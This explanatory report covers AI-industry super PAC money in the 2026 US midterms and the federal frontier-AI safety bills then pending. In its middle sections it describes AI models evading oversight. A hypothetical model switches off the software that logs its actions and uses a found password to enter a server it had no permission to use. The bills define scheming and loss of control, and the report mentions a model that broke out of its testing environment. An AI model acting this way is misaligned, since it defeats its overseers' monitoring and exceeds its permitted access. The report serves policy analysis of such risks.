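# AI industry money in the 2026 US elections and its effect on federal AI safety bills

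## The dispute over AI rules and how political money entered it

In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of political groups spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races in a dispute over how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and seek stronger safeguards on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Its best-known backer was Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

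Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models when AI industry money began entering the elections, and it still had passed none by election day. It did have draft bills, some of which dealt with AI systems that escape their developers' control and with who should test powerful models and when. Did the election money make such bills more likely to pass, less likely, or neither?

### How the money may legally move

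A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions use their own funds for independent expenditures, which are messages urging votes for or against a named candidate, made without coordinating with any candidate or party. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court then reasoned that if such spending carries no risk of corruption, the government cannot cap contributions to groups that do nothing else. An ordinary PAC can take at most $5,000 a year from one person, while a super PAC can take any amount from any donor except foreign nationals and federal contractors.

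Super PACs must spend independently of candidates. If a committee makes an advertisement at a candidate's request or suggestion, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The courts reason that an advertisement made without the candidate's help is worth less to the candidate and harder to trade for a promise. That reasoning addresses bribery, but it leaves open whether spending will legally deter other members of Congress, such as one who hesitates to sponsor an AI bill after watching a group spend $8 million against somebody else.

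Super PACs must name their donors in periodic reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but they must report their spending on races sooner. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. When fewer than 20 days remain before the election, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. The public can therefore follow the advertising almost day by day but learns who paid for it only later.

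Some donors may never be publicly named. Each network also has a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit that may do some election work. It must report its own independent expenditures once they reach $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, but it generally does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor and the original donors may remain unnamed, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* pointed out years ago. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First's nonprofit sent millions of dollars to super PACs this way. Leading the Future's nonprofit also keeps its donors private, but it mainly runs issue ads.

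The FEC needs four commissioners to impose a fine or open an audit, and it had not had four since 1 May 2025, as NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* reported. The FEC (2026) confirmed in a court notice of 24 April 2026 that it still lacked a quorum. It kept publishing reports, so the figures in the filings are available, but it could not fine a committee for filing a misleading report.

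Both networks keep separate super PACs for the two parties:

| Network | Democratic races | Republican races | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | American Mission | Build American AI |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Public First Action |

The law doesn't require separate committees for each party, and Public First also has a third, bipartisan one, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The likely reason for the split is that much of the money went to primaries, where each party chooses its candidate. A Republican primary voter will probably not warm to an advertisement from a committee that is also helping to elect Democrats. A group that wants a federal statute also needs support from both parties, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Former members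 of Congress front the two party arms of Public First: Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of cases and found that Congress rarely overrides state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The strictness of those federal rules varies considerably. When food companies asked for relief from differing state nutrition label requirements, Congress wrote strict national rules and let the states enforce them. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced the requirement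 with a much weaker one.

The first big attempt to override state AI laws offered no federal rules to replace them. A 2025 budget bill nearly barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Leading the Future launched within two months. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) says the industry turned to elections because it had lost in Congress. The timing is consistent with that motive but can't establish it alone.

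California and New York enacted frontier AI safety laws in late 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois followed in July 2026 and, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, became the first state to also make developers hire independent auditors. Preemption became the main dividing line because these three laws, in force or on the way, were the only statutes of this kind in the country, and a preemption bill would remove them. The argument centered on how good the federal substitute would be and whether it would arrive at the same time as preemption.

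Industry groups say that fifty different regimes would slow development and help China. State rules for frontier models had not yet diverged much. The three state laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI endorsed this pattern, which it called "reverse federalism", as a de facto national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins had also found no chaos of conflicting rules in September 2025. But they thought the case for federal rules was strongest for frontier models, since companies build a model once and sell it everywhere. Given the audit clause in Illinois's law, a developer could reasonably worry about what other states would add.

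### What the networks said they wanted

In its launch statement, carried in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with "those who support that agenda". Its super PACs would back some candidates and attack others, and its nonprofits would score legislators' records and answer critics. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's job as promoting federal regulation in place of state regulation.

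By the following May, the network's tone was milder. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, spoke of a "strong and smart national regulatory framework", and the group said its main goal was to elect candidates of both parties who would prevent a state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People at Public First accused their opponents of talking about a federal standard while fighting any regulation.

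Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists Public First Action's priorities as more public visibility into AI companies, limits on chip exports, rules for grave dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and no preemption "without a strong federal standard". Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

The two lists overlap more than the advertising war suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both networks want to protect children online, talk about China, and can accept some national standard. Vlasto denied opposing state laws as such and pointed to his network's support for New York's RAISE Act after the governor had weakened it. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" once Washington had a comprehensive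 approach.

They disagree about whether federal law may replace state law before strong federal safeguards exist, and a draft bill soon showed how differently people can interpret "strong". In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to preempt state laws on AI development for three years while requiring large developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. Carson, who also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A person can accept preemption in principle and still reject every actual proposal, just as Leading the Future can easily favor regulation in principle until it has to accept a particular rule.

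### Loss of control and evaluation

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator. For example, a system given a long task might switch off the software monitoring it because the monitoring gets in the way. This differs from misuse, in which the model follows instructions and the danger comes from the person giving them. Bills define loss of control differently. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have developers explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight" while the company uses it internally.

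An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software, or put it in a simulated office and see whether it stays within the limits on its access. The developer, an outside firm, or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department can run the test. An audit checks whether the company followed its safety rules, and may not involve any new test of the model. Legislation includes both because a model's tendency to evade control is hard to detect from outside the company before it does damage.

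CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules. Most of the US state bills in the comparison covered loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Who must check for these risks is contested, and proposals to require outside evaluation have had less success. New York legislators dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California legislators added it to their bill and then removed it.

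Washington took up AI safety late. CSIS dates its shift to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary one. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Mythos mostly raised fears of misuse, but testing is a natural response to other fears about AI as well.

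### From the first super PAC to the midterms

- Late August 2025: Leading the Future goes public with $100 million in planned funding, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts its frontier safety law, by the dates that the privacy association IAPP gives.
- October 2025: Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, enters the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Build American AI prepares its first advertisements.
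- November 2025: Carson and Stewart's plans for Public First become public. House Republican leaders consider attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, an attempt that later fails.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. KPMG dates the White House's follow-up recommendations to Congress to 20 March 2026.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, subject to amendments that become law in March.
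- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announces a $20 million gift to Public First Action.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft.
- 23 June 2026: Bores loses the primary.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois enacts its law.
- 21 July 2026: Anthropic gives another $20 million.
- September 2026: Some House Democrats ask the Speaker to delay a recess until the House passes AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.
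- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027.

### How election money could change a bill's prospects

Campaign spending can affect a bill only if it changes what someone in Congress does. There seem to be four ways this could happen.

Political spending could change who is elected, but to affect AI bills this way, it has to decide the race, the winner has to differ from the loser on AI, and the difference has to matter in a body of 535 people. These conditions are hard to meet. A network that backs safe favorites will win most of its races without changing who is elected. In NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the technology critic Molly White said of Bores that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous impact on the eventual rules. Even a friendly majority might not be enough, because a bill from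 the new Congress would still have to survive the president's veto, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

The money could also frighten people who already hold office. White thought one of the super PACs' major aims was to send a message to other candidates, with each victory serving as "sort of a threat". Deterrence is cheaper by comparison, since one expensive defeat can influence hundreds of legislators. But it works only if they believe the money caused the defeat, if some of them were willing to support a safety bill in the first place, and if they don't expect to be rescued. Carson's promise bears on the last condition. Deterrence is hard to study because its main effect is that legislators don't introduce bills.

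Election spending could also give donors more access to lawmakers. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told NPR that this spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes a law. A sign of this would be a change in a bill's text that follows a donor's wishes, such as a softer audit clause. But the same companies also lobby, and OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on it in 2025. Lobbyists can get meetings without help from a super PAC, so it would be hard to tell whether election spending led to the change.

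The last possibility is that the money changes what voters hear, and therefore which positions politicians think are safe. Advertisements that never mention AI can't do this directly, and the commentator danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, expected Leading the Future's to be about issues such as healthcare and inflation, as the cryptocurrency industry's were in 2024. But he also expected the fight itself to make news. If so, both networks' spending would draw attention to AI, whereas its other effects might cancel out. Since polls show that most voters want more regulation, even the industry's spending could end up helping supporters of regulation. Anthropic (2026) gave raising "the salience of this urgent policy debate" as one reason for its second gift. That salience may not have risen very far, since Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue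 Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

Mythos complicates all four. The model arrived in the middle of the primary season. In July, Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills, and he linked the increase to worry about what the newest models could do. A bill that gained support in the summer of 2026 may have done so because of the campaign money, the models, or both.

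## What the federal bills would require on loss of control and testing

Two pairs of legislators wrote the most detailed federal proposals on loss of control and testing. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which the government would test advanced models itself. Obernolte and Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and reworked its rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act rely mainly on private auditors.

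One example can illustrate all three texts. Suppose a very large developer is using an unreleased model to write and run its own software. On a Monday, engineers find that during a long task the model switched off the program that logs its actions, then used a password it had found to get into a server it had no permission to use. The engineers shut the model down. Nobody has been harmed, and no customer has ever had access to the model.

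### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, or S. 2938, covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests these systems and collects data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The program's red teams, which simulate attacks, would have to use methods at least as strong as those used outside the lab to bypass a model's safeguards. The department would also arrange classified assessments by outside experts where possible, and would give each developer a formal report on the results.

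The bill defines loss of control, one kind of adverse incident, very broadly. A system is out of control if it disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, acts outside its intended scope, pursues goals its designers didn't intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers unpredictable behavior that is harmful to humanity. Only this last category mentions harm, so a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would meet the definition. Scheming is a separate kind of incident, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

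Such a broad definition is less of a problem here because it only determines what the government tests for. It would be a serious flaw in a law that made companies report every case.

Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over materials on request, which could include the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a developer that cooperates fully could still release the model after a terrible report.

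The Monday case fits several parts of the definition, but the developer would not have to tell anyone because the bill does not require incident reports. The Energy Department could test the model, since a developer's duties begin as early as the training run, and it could request the records if it learned of the episode. The bar on deployment would not apply, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The developer would face the fine only if it refused to cooperate, not for the model's behavior.

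The lack of a passing grade can be defended, because it is hard to set one before anyone knows what the tests can measure. The sponsors designed the program to collect evidence for later regulation. The department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The lack of a duty to report incidents is harder to defend, since real incidents would also provide evidence.

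Developers would have good reason to worry about giving the government their weights, which are valuable enough to be a target for theft. Classified handling is a partial answer, and the Energy Department already guards nuclear weapons secrets. A more basic objection is that the government should leave testing to the companies. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said of them that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Hawley argued that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The bill goes further than that, since it would also have the department draft options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization.

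### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner before Trahan joined him, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their draft covered schools, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier models, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier model rules as the most important part for many companies.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the framework would explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what level of risk makes it act, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Developers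 would also publish a report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended use and risk assessments.

The draft would give CAISI a basis in statute, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. CAISI would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems, and license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. These auditors would check whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check matters more because a developer could fully follow a weak framework.

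Developers would have to give the auditors access, but the summary doesn't mention any requirement to give CAISI models to test. The draft would therefore strengthen the government's testing body while leaving the mandatory checks to private firms. Another provision would have the Energy Department and the government's standards institute run testbeds in collaboration with companies and laboratories.

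If the Monday case qualified as a "critical safety incident", the developer would have to report it to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be a long delay if the model had copied itself elsewhere. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report or to follow the framework, but not for losing control of the model itself. If the developer hid the incident and an engineer reported the violation, the draft would protect the engineer from retaliation and provide double back pay if the developer fired them.

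Under the preemption clause, states could still enforce general laws, hear ordinary injury suits and regulate how people use AI. The summary gives no expiry date for the federal safety rules, but preemption would end after three years, and the states would then regain their powers unless Congress took further action.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors responded, in a statement quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy could last only "if it’s written by both parties". According to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the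 Great American AI Act* (2026), they had released the text to collect objections before introducing a bill.

Officials had recently intervened against an AI company under laws not written with frontier models in mind, and without giving the company due process. LawAI argued that this was a serious problem even if the decision was right, and that Congress should fix it as soon as possible. The sponsors' summary of the June draft describes no procedure for stopping a dangerous model, but the July bill includes a long one.

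### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It uses the same training threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and sorts developers by size. Any company that has trained a model that meets the threshold, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large developer has also earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Developers in each larger category must also meet all the duties of the smaller ones.

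The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given weapons help that people couldn't get from public sources, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

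Companies would have to report "critical safety incidents," including some that harm nobody. These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The exception for tests is sensible because a company that had to report every alarming test result would have a reason to run fewer tests.

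The bill does not define loss of control, yet the term triggers a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million a day. S. 2938 has the opposite problem, a very broad definition with few consequences. In the Monday case, the company could argue that it never lost control, since its engineers shut the model down. A regulator could answer that the model was out of control until the engineers noticed. The bill orders new rules on several subjects within 180 days, but none on what loss of control means.

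A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write those rules, receive the incident reports and license the auditors. The rules would include minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers would have to publish and follow. The developers would choose their own risk thresholds within any limits the Under Secretary set. They would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

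Each large developer would have to hire an outside firm once a year to check whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither the firm nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The organization could look at unredacted records and the company's systems, and it would have to examine internal use as well as public release.

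A developer's safeguards count as "adequate" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure diseases could therefore pass with a higher risk than one that writes advertisements. This is familiar cost-benefit reasoning, but estimates of both quantities will be very rough, and the developer, which pays the auditor, will emphasize the benefits.

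Auditors would be almost immune from lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This weakens one reason for auditors to be careful. But few firms would certify frontier models if a single mistake could bankrupt them, and the Under Secretary could still revoke the license of an auditor whose clients turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

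#### The Monday case under the bill

If the incident counts as loss of control, the developer would have to report it to the Under Secretary by Thursday and state whether it involved internal use. The bill does not expressly require the developer to tell its auditor. But if the auditor learned of the incident and concluded that its last favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. Within three weeks of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to submit its response, along with the auditor's opinion of that response. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

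An "assessment" under the bill is a review of the company's framework, governance and safeguards, so the government still would not necessarily test the model. Auditors may run tests, and they must list the benchmarks they plan to use when they apply for a license, but the bill does not require any particular test for loss of control.

If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. The order would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke it could go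 to prison for up to ten years.

The Monday case probably would not reach that point. Switching off a log is alarming, but the Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The developer would pay no penalty as long as it reported on time and followed its framework.

The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would largely address LawAI's complaint about improvised powers and due process, though an official who gave another reason, such as foreign espionage, might still be able to use other laws.

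The bill would closely supervise internal use of AI models at companies with products, but would barely supervise it at a well-funded laboratory without them. Suppose a developer has spent $3 billion but sells nothing because it keeps its models for its own research. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. It also would not have to publish reports on its models if it never released them.

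### What changed between June and July

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for all large developers; no schedule in the sponsors' summary | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, plus licensed assessments at least every six months for very large ones |
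| Who oversees the system | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | A new Under Secretary, with no budget in the bill |
| Emergency suspension | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws | No laws aimed at model development, for three years | No new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date |

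Most of these changes made the federal rules stricter, but others removed the whistleblower clause and the funding. The new Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The bill also orders a good deal of other work, which would need separate funding.

The July bill would still preempt state laws, but more narrowly and with no expiration date. Under the June draft, a state law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted books in their training data would probably have been unenforceable for three years. The July bill would leave such a law in force because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Both versions would preempt the audit requirement in Illinois's law. In September, Roll Call was still describing a three-year preemption, but that limit was in the June draft.

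The clause stops states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a lawyer for California might argue that "new" spares existing laws. The sponsors evidently did not intend this, since the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California and Illinois laws and New York's RAISE Act as the kind of statute the clause targets. The clause also protects AI developers of every size, including those too small for most of the federal duties. A state could not require a laboratory with no revenue to hire an auditor, even though the federal government would not require it either.

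### The argument over the July bill

Nat Purser, the US policy director of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had been worried about the earlier draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the revised version the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions".

Others objected to the basic bargain. In September, a coalition led by Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that any federal framework should at least include safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act includes the audits but does not let states go further. It only partly meets the demand for government standards, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and companies would choose their own thresholds. Maria Cantwell,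 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed preempting the states if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing.

The sponsors mostly replied that the bill could pass and that Congress could add to it. The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but an important first step (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later said that it should "just be the start". Their reply would be stronger if the preemption clause still had an end date. The June draft would have let safety advocates return to the states after three years, but under the July bill they would need another act of Congress to do so.

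Republican sponsor Scott Franklin responded to fears of too much regulation by saying the bill would reach only a handful of companies. His colleague Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly prevent such secrecy. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary in confidence, with copies to state attorneys general who asked for them, and Congress would get anonymous totals once a year starting in 2028. The public would see redacted audit reports.

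The bill also covers reporting an escape in much more detail than preventing one. A month after introducing the bill, Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, prompted the request.

### Other proposals and where the bills stood

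A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would address loss of control more directly by requiring powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, Roll Call reported. The bill is meant for cases in which, unlike in the Monday case, engineers can't or won't stop the model themselves. A switch does not help much if nobody knows that the model is misbehaving, so it would complement a duty to test or report.

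John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another AI bill. They had not released its text by mid-September, and Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction".

None of these bills had come to a vote in either chamber by then. S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later he was still recommending it to colleagues. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, so there was nothing to vote on. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month. Eleven other AI bills did clear committee, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)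 found that none had reached the House floor.

On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. On the same day, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline for a separate bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so any that do not pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

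## What finance filings show about Leading the Future

The super PACs in the Leading the Future network raised about $76 million from outside donors for the 2026 elections. Nearly 99 percent of it came from two sources: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Published totals for the network range from $50.8 million to more than $140 million. Most of these figures cover different periods or groups, and some count the same money twice.

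### Who runs it and how the money moves

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Vlasto was a press secretary to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and later the chief spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, before the network launched.

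The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, dates from 15 August 2025. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, said in a complaint to the FEC that the committee collects the large gifts but had bought no election advertising of its own by spring 2026. The committee passes the money to American Mission, which registered on 20 August 2025, and to Think Big, which registered in mid-October.

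Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter lists transfers of $5 million to each of the two super PACs on 24 February and $3 million on 4 March to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. Each super PAC got another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that by mid-October Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future and only $500,000 from anyone else. This makes the original donors less convenient to look up, but it hides little, because Leading the Future has to name its own donors.

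The funding of a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, is harder to trace. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the group as a late addition that supports candidates friendly to data centers and began advertising only in mid-October. It had reported no income by the end of September, yet it spent $2.5 million on one Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Voters there may well have cast their ballots before any filing listed a donor.

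### The donors

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million each | 22 August 2025 | Lead committee |
| Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | $12.5 million each | 12 September 2025 | Lead committee |
| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | By the end of 2025 | American Mission |
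| Perplexity, an AI company | $100,000 | By the end of 2025 | Lead committee |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | 11 February 2026 | Lead committee |

The February gift shows how hard it can be to separate a company's money from its owners'. The filing lists one payment of $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, the firm's legal entity, and then attributes half of that same payment to each founder. NOTUS (2026) reported that the two men had given their August money personally. But the Campaign Legal Center's complaint, which draws on FEC data, lists $50 million from the firm by late April, so the firm may have made the August payment too.

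The Brockmans' money is a clearer case of individual giving. OpenAI does not appear among the donors to these super PACs, so the common shorthand "OpenAI's super PAC" is wrong if it means that the company paid. But the gifts are not purely personal, because Lehane advised Greg Brockman on his political spending, and Brockman has said that the spending serves OpenAI's mission.

By the autumn OpenAI's leaders sounded less keen. Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). The same month Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Neither remark formally describes the company's relation to the group. Altman was judging results, and he spoke after the network had spent most of what it would spend.

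### Why the published totals differ

At the end of January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. But its super PACs' filings for the same months showed a total of $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

The $50.8 million figure is the correct total of the 2025 gifts in the table above. Adding up the receipts of the three super PACs that existed then would give about $61 million, because the lead committee had passed $10 million to the other two by December. That money would be counted once when the donors gave it and again when Think Big and American Mission received it.

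Double counting can't explain the other $74 million, since the network's figure was higher and the transfers total only $10 million. The announcement covered the network's nonprofit side, which the super PACs' reports leave out. It may also have included money that was pledged but not yet received. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million arrived in February, and Brockman's second $25 million never arrived. If the January figure included both, the gap falls to about $24 million.

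The cash figures fit this explanation fairly well. Pledges don't count as cash, so the nonprofits would have to hold the $20 million difference between the announced $70 million and the reported $49.6 million. They would have spent the remaining few million during the autumn, when Build American AI was starting to advertise. No public document confirms this reconstruction, and a different mix of pledges and nonprofit money could produce the same totals.

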